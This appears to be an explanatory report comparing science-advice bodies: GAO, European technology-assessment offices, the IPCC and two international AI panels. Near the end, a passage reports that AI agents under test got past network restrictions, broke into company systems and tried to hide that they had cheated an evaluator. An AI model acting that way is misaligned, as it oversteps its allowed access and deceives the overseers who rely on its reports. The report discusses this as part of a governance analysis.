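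In June 2025 House Republicans proposed $415.4 million for GAO, $396.5 million less than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025). The Appropriations Committee approved a cut of nearly half by 34 votes to 28 (Roll Call 2025). Senators from both parties did not want the cut, and their committee kept funding at $811.9 million. In May 2026 the House committee voted, again by 34 to 28, for $611.9 million, a cut of a quarter. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, warned that the 2026 cut could eliminate more than 1,000 jobs.

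Senate Republicans responded in November with a draft that would give GAO $860 million, nearly 6% more than in 2026 (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). On 8 December, three days before temporary funding was due to run out, the House Appropriations Committee announced a package with full-year funding for the legislative branch, which would settle GAO's budget if it passed (*Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026).

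The dispute has little to do with technology assessment, but GAO's science team has no separate budget to protect it. The team is harder to abolish than OTA was, because OTA was small and stood alone, but the team can still lose staff over a legal opinion about foreign aid.

GAO's leadership is also in question. A comptroller general serves for 15 years, and the last one retired in 2025. The law requires a bipartisan panel of legislators to recommend at least three candidates to the president (Krawzak, 2026, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*). Republicans skipped the panel's deliberations. On 16 November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, which had fought GAO over the withheld money. Ueland's boss there, Russ Vought, had called GAO "hyper partisan". *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak,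 2026) reports objections from Democrats and doubts from two Republican senators, one of whom thought the choice too partisan for such a long and independent post. A Senate committee advanced the nomination, but the other Republican, Thom Tillis, blocked its inclusion in a group vote (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*).

OTA's board could not hire a director without votes from both parties. Under the Tech FUTURES bill, the comptroller general would choose the science team's director after consulting committees, so the team's independence from the White House would depend heavily on who was comptroller general.

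### Five offices in Europe

European parliaments have tried several ways of dividing the work between politicians and experts.

| Office | Who sets the agenda | Who pays | Who writes | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), Britain | A board of MPs, peers and outside scientists | Both Houses of Parliament; outside funders support many of its fellows | Staff and visiting doctoral students | POST, after outside review |
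| Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB), Germany | The Bundestag's research committee | The Bundestag, under a contract | Researchers at a scientific institute, with commissioned experts | The committee accepts the report; the institute answers for its content |
| Parliamentary Office for Scientific and Technological Assessment (OPECST), France | Leaders of either house, party groups, committees, or 60 deputies or 40 senators | Both houses | Deputies and senators, helped by parliamentary staff | The office's 36 legislators |
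| Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), European Parliament | A panel of members drawn from the committees | The European Parliament | Outside contractors or the Parliament's own researchers | The panel oversees the study; the authors answer for its content |
| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | Its own board, after consulting parliament and others | The science ministry, through the national academy of sciences | Its own researchers | The institute |

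Legislators control which questions most of these offices study, but France's OPECST is the only one where they also write the reports. These legislators question experts at hearings, and a scientific council advises them. A finding by a deputy and a senator is likely to reach their colleagues, and it has more legitimacy because the two often come from rival parties. Its credibility is harder to secure, because politicians weigh the evidence and their colleagues vote on whether to publish it.

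Germany separates the roles more sharply. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and its predecessor have run TAB since 1990 under contracts that the Bundestag renews every few years. Members from each party group steer the studies and usually agree on subjects by consensus, so the majority cannot simply use TAB against the opposition. TAB's researchers work for a scientific institute with a reputation outside politics. Legislators cannot dismiss them individually, but they could give the contract to another organization.

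Britain's POST started in 1989 with funding from donations, and the two Houses of Parliament made it permanent only in 2001. Its best-known product is a four-page briefing, often drafted by a doctoral student on a placement of about three months. The European Parliament's STOA can hire specialists for a single study without keeping them on staff, but it must check each contractor for conflicts of interest. The Dutch Rathenau Institute is the most separate from its parliament. Its board has more freedom to choose subjects than the other offices, though a minister appoints the board and provides most of the funding.

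### How Denmark's board lost its state role

The Danish Board of Technology was legally required to advise parliament and government and to encourage public debate. It was known abroad for its consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts and then wrote a report. In late 2011 a newly elected government removed the board's annual grant from the state budget, and parliament repealed the law that established the board. Scholars and sister organisations in other countries protested without success. In 2012 the board became a non-profit foundation, which is funded through projects, many of them paid for by the European Union.

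The board's small grant came from a single line in the government's budget, so one budget decision was enough to end its public role. Its reputation abroad counted for little with the people who made that decision. The Flemish Parliament closed its own technology institute a year later. TAB and the Rathenau Institute, however, have each survived for more than 30 years on one main funder. TAB's contract gives it some protection, because a hostile majority would have to break the contract or wait for it to expire. The Danish board was backed by a law, but the majority that cut the grant could also repeal the law.

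The Danish foundation kept its methods and much of its expertise, but it lost its standing claim on parliament's attention. Its work now depends on which projects it can get funded.

### How quickly they dealt with AI

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 surprised all these offices. TAB was among the quickest to respond. In April 2023 it published a study by Steffen Albrecht of how ChatGPT and similar language models worked and where they failed, with particular attention to education and research. Legislators discussed it in committee that month. GAO issued a two-page explainer on generative AI in June 2023, and POST and the Rathenau Institute published theirs in December. OPECST's report came out in November 2024. Its three authors came from the National Rally, the Republicans and the Socialists.

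The order reflects differences in format more than in national design. TAB wrote a background paper rather than a full assessment, which often takes it well over a year. OPECST's report covered the whole field and needed support from colleagues in every party. GAO's explainers generally take about three months, and its first full assessments of generative AI appeared in 2024. None of these publications could stay current for long. A good explanation of how language models are trained stays accurate longer than an account of what they can do, so an office that separates the two has less to rewrite. GAO has kept adding short pieces, including one on AI agents in September 2025.

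GAO does its fastest work on AI by advising Congress directly, without writing a report. In 2023 and 2024 its experts gave committees and members technical advice on AI more than 67 times. They once answered a committee chair's questions on a draft bill in less than 24 hours, and they advised another committee's staff for six months while it prepared several AI bills. This is close to what the staff interviewed for the NAPA study asked for, and it would suit the congressional aide with a bill to draft. But the advice does not go through the outside review that GAO's published assessments receive, and a bill's opponents cannot challenge it if they have not seen it.

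## How does the IPCC let governments approve a report that scientists write?

GAO gives its quickest advice on AI privately, to one committee at a time. By contrast, governments help plan the reports of the IPCC, the international climate panel. They also comment on the drafts and agree on the wording of each summary with the scientists, line by line.

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 countries now belong to it. Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own. Their three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how people can adapt, and ways to cut emissions. Each group writes a long report with a short summary for policymakers, and a synthesis report then combines the three. Like OTA, the IPCC aims to inform policy without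 prescribing it.

### Choosing the questions and the authors

An assessment cycle begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Participants can be nominated by governments, the Bureau and more than 280 observer organisations, which include universities and campaign groups. The Bureau is a group of climate experts whom governments elect to lead the work for a whole cycle, and its members choose who attends. Governments, sitting together as the Panel, then decide whether to go ahead and agree the outline, schedule and budget. A government can therefore try to keep a subject it dislikes out of the outline before anyone has written about it.

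Governments can nominate authors but cannot appoint them. Under the IPCC's rulebook (IPCC 2013), the Bureau members in charge of each working group select authors from the nominations, or from other experts whose publications they know. They must look for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and veterans, a balance of men and women, and normally at least two authors from developing countries. The authors must describe any rival view that has significant scientific support. The IPCC thus balances opinions, and deals with financial and professional stakes under a separate policy.

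Some governments still object to the choice of authors. At a session in Bangkok in March 2026, Russia complained that the selection for the current cycle had been unfair to it. Templeton and Wilkins (2026) recorded the complaint in *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, written for the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, whose reporters can attend the IPCC's closed meetings.

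### Three rounds of review

Experts review the first draft, and anyone can register as a reviewer by declaring relevant expertise. Experts and governments then review a second draft, together with the first version of the summary. Governments also comment on the final draft of the summary before they meet to approve it. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who had no part in writing it and check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment. The authors must reply in writing to each comment on the first two drafts. When the IPCC publishes the report, it also publishes those drafts, the comments and the replies.

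Reviewers sent in 206,478 comments during the last completed cycle, the Sixth Assessment, which ended in March 2023, according to the IPCC (2024). About 61,500 concerned the first drafts of the three main reports and about 124,000 the second drafts. Almost 14,000 came from the governments' final review, and the remaining 6,841 concerned the synthesis report. These counts don't measure how well the authors dealt with the comments, but the replies are public, so anyone who doubts a finding can look up whether a reviewer raised the same doubt and what the authors answered.

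### Approving the summary and accepting the report

Governments *approve* the summary for policymakers of an IPCC report but *accept* the full report. To approve the summary, delegates discuss it line by line, with authors present, until all the governments in the room agree. To accept the full report, governments confirm that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject. They do not negotiate its sentences, and its cover has to state that they have not approved it in detail. For the synthesis report, delegates go through the longer text section by section and the summary line by line.

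After acceptance, authors can change the chapters only to fix grammar, make small edits or keep them consistent with the approved summary. They must list the consistency changes in writing. Negotiations over the summary can therefore lead to changes in the chapters, but the list shows readers where.

The rulebook gives authors a modest role in the approval session, where delegates should consult the lead authors on whether the summary matches the report. In practice, the authors have more power. They decide whether a government's amendment is scientifically correct, according to *IPCC AR6 made easy*, a guide from the German climate service GERICS. Live Science describes this as a veto over any text that the chapter authors consider inaccurate. When the authors reject a government's wording, they can offer a version that the chapter supports.

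Each government also has a veto, because approval requires consensus. Although the authors can keep false sentences out of the summary, they cannot stop a government from removing true ones. The summary can therefore have the same kind of omissions that make company briefings risky for a congressional aide. The difference is that whatever governments remove from the summary stays in the published chapters.

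### What governments cut in 2014

Delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin for six days in April 2014 to approve the summary on cutting emissions. Someone had leaked an earlier draft, so outsiders could compare it with the approved version. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, found that governments had deleted or changed several paragraphs and figures. The most conspicuous cut removed text and charts that showed the emissions of four groups of countries, sorted by income.

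Developing countries had objected to these charts. According to newspaper accounts that The Third Pole quoted, they feared that the charts would help industrialised countries, which they held historically responsible for climate change, to reopen the question of who should bear the cost of action. Some objections were about method. One comment in the IPCC's record of the final government review pointed out that countries move between income groups as they grow richer, so a group's emissions in different years may come from different sets of countries. The complaint is reasonable, but a footnote could have addressed it.

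Saudi Arabia also disputed the income groups in a formal note of "substantial reservation", which nine other countries reportedly signed, according to Inter Press Service's *IPCC Climate Report Calls for “Major Institutional Change”* (2014). Bolivia filed its own dissent, criticising the report for neglecting non-market ways to cooperate. Such notes let a government record its disagreement with a report it has accepted.

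Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, protested in an open letter that month that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the text on his subject. They had rejected anything at odds with their countries' positions in climate negotiations, he wrote, so policymakers had in effect written the summary themselves.

### Does approval weaken the findings?

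The Berlin cuts are the best-known case but may not be typical. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with approved texts and found that summaries usually grew during government review and approval, by 17 to 53%. They shrank where the subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree. In the one summary the researchers followed through every stage, most changes came before the approval session began, as the summary's authors responded to written comments. Some of the researchers had helped run the working group on impacts, so they had a professional stake in defending the process, but the drafts are public and a sceptic could repeat the comparison. A summary can also grow longer while stating its findings less plainly.

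When delegates approved the final summary of the Sixth Assessment in 2023, Finland wanted it to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to a journalist's reading of the meeting record, reported in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Yet Saudi Arabia and the other governments all approved a sentence in the same summary stating that human activities, mainly through greenhouse gas emissions, have "unequivocally caused global warming".

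Defenders of approval rely on sentences like that one. A government that has agreed to a finding line by line cannot easily call it the invention of foreign scientists, and its negotiators can start from the finding instead of arguing over it. The IPCC (2024) defends the procedure in a similar way, describing it as a dialogue between the scientists who write a report and the governments that will use it.

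Approval is a limited commitment. Governments approved a special report on 1.5°C of global warming in October 2018, but two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" it. Approval also does not commit a country's next government. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the IPCC. The IPCC answered that participation had always been voluntary and that no formal withdrawal was necessary, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*.

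Approval removes material that some governments find awkward, and a minister who reads only the summary will miss it. But approval also makes the remaining statements harder for opponents of climate policy to dismiss, because oil exporters and small island states have both approved them. The approved summary is best read as the minimum that every government present would agree to. Readers who want the authors' fuller judgement can turn to the technical summary and the chapters, which governments accept without rewriting.

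### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's worst public embarrassment came from a passage that governments had not negotiated. A chapter of its 2007 report on impacts claimed that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if they kept melting at the current rate. The date never appeared in the summary for policymakers. The chapter cited a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's views. No peer-reviewed study supported the date. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors kept it.

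In late 2009 the IPCC's chair publicly dismissed a paper, released by India's environment ministry, that doubted such rapid melting. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the date was poorly substantiated and that the authors had not properly applied its procedures. The mistake did not overturn the report's main conclusions, but it gave critics an example that anyone could understand. It also showed that advice can lose its independence from advocates by citing their work, even if no advocate sits on the panel.

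The IPCC and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. The council published its review on 31 August 2010, and the IPCC made improvements as a result, as Hicks and Ward recount. The reviewers thought the assessment process had worked well overall. They criticised how authors had handled some review comments and non-peer-reviewed sources, and pointed out that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors.

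Over the next two years governments changed the rules. Their decisions at Kampala, in IPCC (2011), covered the quality and transparency of review and how to run approval sessions. Under the current rules, newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources for scientific claims, which would have ruled out the original source of the 2035 date. There is also a protocol for investigating and correcting possible errors, so the response no longer depends on the chair's first reaction. An executive committee took on decisions between the yearly sessions. The council had wanted it to include independent members, some from outside climate science, but governments filled it with the IPCC's own leaders.

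### How the IPCC checks for conflicts of interest

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, which governments adopted in 2011, covers the Bureau, lead authors, review editors and the professional staff who support the working groups. It concerns interests that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage, and it exempts views from which the person does not stand to gain. Candidates disclose their interests on a form before they take up a role. Someone with a conflict that cannot be resolved may serve only if their contribution is unique and the IPCC can manage the conflict.

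Bureau members in each working group check the conflict-of-interest forms of authors and review editors, and report every year to the Conflict of Interest Committee, which checks the Bureau members' own forms. The committee consists mostly of senior IPCC leaders, with legal experts from the two founding organisations, so the leaders are largely judging their colleagues. Templeton and Wilkins record that in February 2026 the committee reviewed the Bureau's updated forms and the working groups' yearly reports and found no conflicts.

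A clean result could mean that the policy keeps conflicted people away, or that the examiners ask too little. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the IPCC keeps the forms confidential, though it is much more open with review comments. The policy also does not cover the government delegates who approve the summary, some of whom represent countries that depend on selling oil. Consensus and the authors' veto are the only checks on them.

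In Bangkok, the IPCC's legal officer advised that, on a list of twelve possible improvements, only the conflict-of-interest item would best be handled by amending the rules themselves. Many countries called the subject a priority, but governments did not agree on how to review the rules and postponed the matter to later meetings.

### Who pays for it

The IPCC does not pay its authors, who generally keep their jobs at universities and research institutes, so none of them loses a salary by displeasing the IPCC or the governments that run it. Authors still depend on their employers, however. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reports that they give hundreds of hours to the work, and people whose employers cannot spare them find it harder to take part.

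The IPCC's trust fund relies on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments. Its largest expense is bringing delegates and scientists from developing countries to meetings. In 2025 the fund received 3.8 million Swiss francs and spent 6.9 million, which left it with 14.7 million. The IPCC (2026) calculated that if contributions stay at that level and spending follows its normal course, the fund will run out by the end of 2028, before the current cycle is complete. To finish the cycle without cuts and keep a reserve for closing down, it would need about 52% more in contributions each year. Inside Climate News attributes part of the decline to the loss of American money. Sweden and South Korea have promised large increases, but by the middle of 2026 the IPCC had received only 19% of that year's budget, according to PINA, a Pacific news service.

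This arrangement protects the IPCC well from industry, since companies do not finance the assessments. It also spreads the IPCC's dependence over many governments, so if one donor leaves, the others can continue. Norway has suggested weighing the pros and cons of seeking donors other than member states, which would mean deciding whose money is acceptable. Meeting online would save a lot of money, but Kenya and others argue that it keeps poorer countries out.

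A government that contributes no money can also stop work that other governments pay for. The Panel adopts its budget by consensus, and without a budget the secretariat cannot spend the money it already holds.

### The deadlock of 2025 and 2026

IPCC cycles usually take six to seven years, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's new panel on AI must report every year. The last IPCC cycle took longer than usual and finished in 2023, nine years after the previous one. The current cycle began in July 2023, and its first approval session, for a special report on cities, is due in 2027. Governments have therefore had no summary to negotiate in 2025 or 2026 and have argued about dates instead.

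Under the Paris Agreement, countries will review their collective progress in a "global stocktake" that ends in late 2028. Many wealthy countries and small island states want all three main reports ready for it. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya are among those that want some reports to come later, and say that developing countries need more time to review drafts. Writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, Bomzan (2026) sets out the case against a faster timetable in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. Authors started only after their selection in August 2025, and the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so the fast schedule would give them less than three years. Even the fastest proposed options would deliver only the physical science report before June 2028.

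The Hangzhou session in early 2025 overran by more than a day and set no deadline. The Lima session that October also ended without one. In Bangkok, delegates spent much of the first day disputing whether the schedule belonged on the agenda, and near the end Canada complained that delegates had heard "basically nothing" about the IPCC's scientific work. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a schedule. It also failed to agree a budget, and its chair, Jim Skea, suspended it. None of these disputes required a government to challenge a finding, but delay alone can make a report much less relevant.

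By then the disputes over money and dates had merged, because some countries rejected budgets that they thought favoured a particular schedule. Skea had told reporters in the spring that he had no "existential angst" about the finances, but by December he was calling the situation "existential". At a three-day online meeting that month, governments agreed a partial budget for 2027, which he described as a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that poor connections and unreliable electricity would make it hard to join. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten took part.

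The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "optimistic" and "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Governments will return to the schedule in Singapore in March 2027, although Skea had warned that they had to settle it before the end of 2026 for all three reports to be out by the end of 2028.

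## How independent are the international scientific panels on AI?

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Governments do not approve its reports, so they cannot stall them as they have stalled the IPCC's. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its members first met. An older project outside the UN, the *International AI Safety Report*, also leaves the final wording to experts. Both are fairly well protected from governments that object to their wording, but less so from industry. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads or helps to lead both.

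### How the UN chose 40 experts

A temporary body advising the UN Secretary-General proposed the UN's scientific panel on AI in 2024. Governments agreed its terms in General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or employers. Like the IPCC, they are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Each year they must summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses, and present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments, companies and other groups. They can also publish shorter "thematic briefs" whenever they see a need.

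In autumn 2025, an open call for members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres put forward a list of 40. He had to balance the list by region and sex, include no more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation, and exclude UN employees.

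In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the full list of panel members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and, according to Inquirer Plus, objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The panel nevertheless includes two American professors.

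Ukraine supported the idea of a panel but worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, which is majority-owned by the Russian state. Like all the members, he has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The promise has some legal weight, since members count as UN "experts on mission" and are subject to UN conduct rules, but it doesn't change who pays their salaries.

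The members elected their own co-chairs in March. One had to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. They chose Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### What governments left unsettled

Negotiators easily agreed that the UN's scientific panel on AI should be independent of industry, but they struggled to agree on its independence from governments. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have a limited channel for guiding the panel's administration and governance, and a bigger part in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any such channel. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a white paper from Oxford, had suggested a council that could amend and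 approve reports by a two-thirds majority, so no single government would have had the veto it has at the IPCC. It also suggested an advisory council for industry. The final resolution includes neither council.

The UN panel has no rules of procedure. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The IPCC's member governments decided how its authors handle review comments, conflicts of interest and disagreement. The UN panel's co-chairs, with up to three vice-chairs, have to work out these rules themselves and then apply them. That makes the panel more independent of governments, but outsiders cannot check whether it follows its rules unless it chooses to publish them.

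The resolution requires candidates to declare all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members to keep their declarations up to date. But governments did not require the panel to publish the declarations, and they did not settle who would decide whether a member needs a waiver or should step aside from a task.

Oweke adds that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for AI work and donors' money. The governments preferred to draw on expertise from across the UN. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from other agencies. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The three people who helped draft and edit the first report answered to the panel on the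 report's content.

When governments review the UN's digital agreements in 2027, they can change the mandate of the UN's scientific panel on AI or decline to continue it, although they cannot delete sentences from its reports. The review comes more than a year before the panel members' terms end in February 2029.

### A report in four months

The panel had planned to present its first annual report in July 2026. Instead, it presented a "preliminary" report and said the first comprehensive one would follow in 2027. Members had met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 online meetings. They mention no outside review of the drafts in their account of how they prepared the report, and they describe wider consultation with external experts as a later step. Without the rounds of review that the IPCC requires, the report is closer to a joint statement by 40 experts than to a reviewed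 assessment.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation built on the fortune of eBay's founder. It gives no amounts and does not separate money from help in kind, so readers cannot tell whether any of the four could close the panel by withdrawing. The resolution requires donors' contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names barely meets that requirement.

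### Members who work for technology companies

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have their main jobs at big American technology companies. According to the biographies in the panel's *Panel Members*, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. Neznamov of Sberbank is a fifth member employed by a large company that builds or sells AI. At least four other members co-founded smaller AI firms.

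The limit of two members per affiliation keeps any one company from dominating the panel, but it does not cap the industry's combined share. If the panel votes, five industry members out of 40 could not win on their own. They could still have considerable influence in a working group of six or seven. Nickel researches the alignment and governance of frontier AI at Meta, so his employer has a direct interest in what the panel concludes about his specialty.

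Few people outside AI companies have worked on the most capable models, so a panel without company employees might misunderstand how developers train and test them. But the panel could get that knowledge without making company employees its authors. The US Office of Technology Assessment put executives on its advisory panels but kept control of the text with its own staff. The European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) sets the rules for a separate panel and excludes people who work for AI providers or have contracts with them that could affect their independence.

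### Disagreement and developers' evidence

The UN panel describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement. Its report carries a disclaimer that it represents "a broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. But the report does record conflicts between studies. For example, it cites a study that found a 15% relative fall in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, along with Danish data showing almost no effect. It also lists subjects on which the panel could not yet draw confident conclusions, including economy-wide productivity and biological weapons.

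The report describes gaps and conflicts in the literature, but it does not show where the panel's members disagreed or how many did. A legislator who reads that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" cannot tell whether all 40 members hold that view strongly or whether a dozen merely chose not to object. The UN panel's consensus also lacks the political value of the IPCC's, because no government has committed itself to the wording.

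The panel acknowledged its dependence on developers. It wrote that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mostly receive whatever test data the developers choose to share. Without rigorous independent testing, it concluded, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel still had to use much of the same evidence to write about frontier models. A security blogger complained in flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* that the report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities relies on two Anthropic pages and a Mozilla post for its claims about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. The blogger added that the Mozilla author was taking part in Anthropic's security programme. The report's reference list confirms that the three sources come from those two organisations.

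Other figures in the report come from more independent sources. The panel's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months comes from work by METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR needs developers' cooperation for some of its work, but it does not sell models. Some critics have called such evidence "developer-adjacent", which blurs the difference between an outside evaluator's findings and a company's account of its own product. It would help readers more if the panel marked which claims rest on the latter.

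### The Umeå critique

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of the panel's independence, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that they had no evidence of capture, but objected that the public was being asked to trust the members because they are scientists. They pointed out that the report does not include declarations of members' interests or explain how the panel chose its priorities or settled disagreements.

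They wanted the panel to publish:

- its method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus;
- records of its deliberations and its answers to outside experts;
- competing views where members disagree, with a stated level of confidence in each;
- declarations of interest for every member, and the size and conditions of every donation.

They also asked for a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, pooled funding that no donor could tie to a particular output, and a firewall between the scientific work and the UN digital office.

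One of the five, Virginia Dignum, disclosed that she had served on the body that proposed the panel. Any professional stake this gives her would be in the panel's success. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that it has received grants from the Omidyar Network, which has also funded the panel.

The article is less convincing on the report's content. It argues that the panel gave too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and too little to the harms of existing systems, and that this reflects the research interests of some prominent members. Yet most of the report's seven subject chapters deal with matters such as health, education, jobs, human rights and child safety. The criticism fits the launch better, since in the press release Bengio spoke of catastrophic harm and Ressa of risks "to our species".

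Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, made a related objection, that the panel defined AI without mentioning the people who build it. The definition does leave them out, but elsewhere in its report the panel wrote that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

### What the panel has published since

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It concerns agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks. Between May and July, these agents got past network restrictions, tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that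 hosts AI models. The brief draws on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. The panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and other fields handle similar dangers but made no recommendations.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief unedited so that world leaders would have it while they were in New York. No IPCC procedure could produce an assessment two months after the event it assesses. The brief also included a finding that a leading developer would not welcome. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel stated that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked".

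The subject made the members' employment more awkward. The panel includes employees of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and of Google and Meta, which compete with OpenAI. Their employers' interests probably conflicted, which offers some protection, though less than a recusal rule would. The panel did not state in its press release whether any member had stepped aside. It repeated its assurances that the secretariat does not direct the science and that the UN does not approve the findings. Those assurances concern independence from the UN and do not address the Umeå proposals on members' interests or donors.

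Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties can range from a direct grant to a shared acquaintance, and some matter much more than others. Published declarations of interest would let readers judge each tie, but the panel's page on its members has only short biographies.

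In October, three of the Umeå researchers criticised the brief itself in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). They argued that the panel had treated a company's failure to secure its tests as a mystery about how machines behave, and had given too little attention to legal liability. They still counted the panel's opacity among their main concerns. Their point about emphasis is fair, but the panel did blame poor security, and it attributed the agents' conduct to "deliberate corporate choices". Much of the dispute is about whether the way developers train agents deserves attention in its own right, and the Umeå researchers have an opinion on that, just as Bengio does.

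A further brief, on how countries can build their capacity to use AI, appeared in November, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. China had urged the panel to make this a "core issue" when the General Assembly appointed the members. This is weak evidence of government influence, because the subject also appears in the resolution and many developing countries care about it. If the panel explained how it picks its topics, readers would not have to guess whether governments had influenced the choice.

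### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* began at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there agreed to support a review of research on the safety of the most capable AI, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, before the next summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, two short updates on new developments came out that autumn, and the second full edition appeared in February 2026. The report has a narrower scope than the UN panel. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and how developers and governments can manage those risks.

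Researchers write the International AI Safety Report under the direction of its chair, Yoshua Bengio. The 2025 edition had 96 contributors, including an advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD. The panel comments on drafts, as do outside academics, campaign groups and companies, including AI developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none of them has a veto. According to the 2025 edition, the writers, led by the chair, had full discretion over its content.

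Developers' comments carry some risk, since a company can press for softer wording about its own products. But a company's influence is easier to limit when it reviews a report than when it helps write it. The writers can accept its corrections and ignore self-serving requests, and they, not the company, are named as authors. If the writers published the comments and their replies, as the IPCC does, outsiders could see what the developers had asked for.

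The British government supports the project through a secretariat at its AI Security Institute, with some help from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. This keeps developers' money out, but it leaves the report dependent on one government, as the Danish Board of Technology was, and a single budget decision in London could end it. The AI Security Institute also has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it needs their cooperation to test their models before release. The writers' discretion over the text reduces this risk but cannot guarantee that there will be another edition.

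### Speed, political support and industry

| | IPCC | UN panel | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one assessment | Usually six to seven years | One year; four months for the preliminary report | About one year, with short updates |
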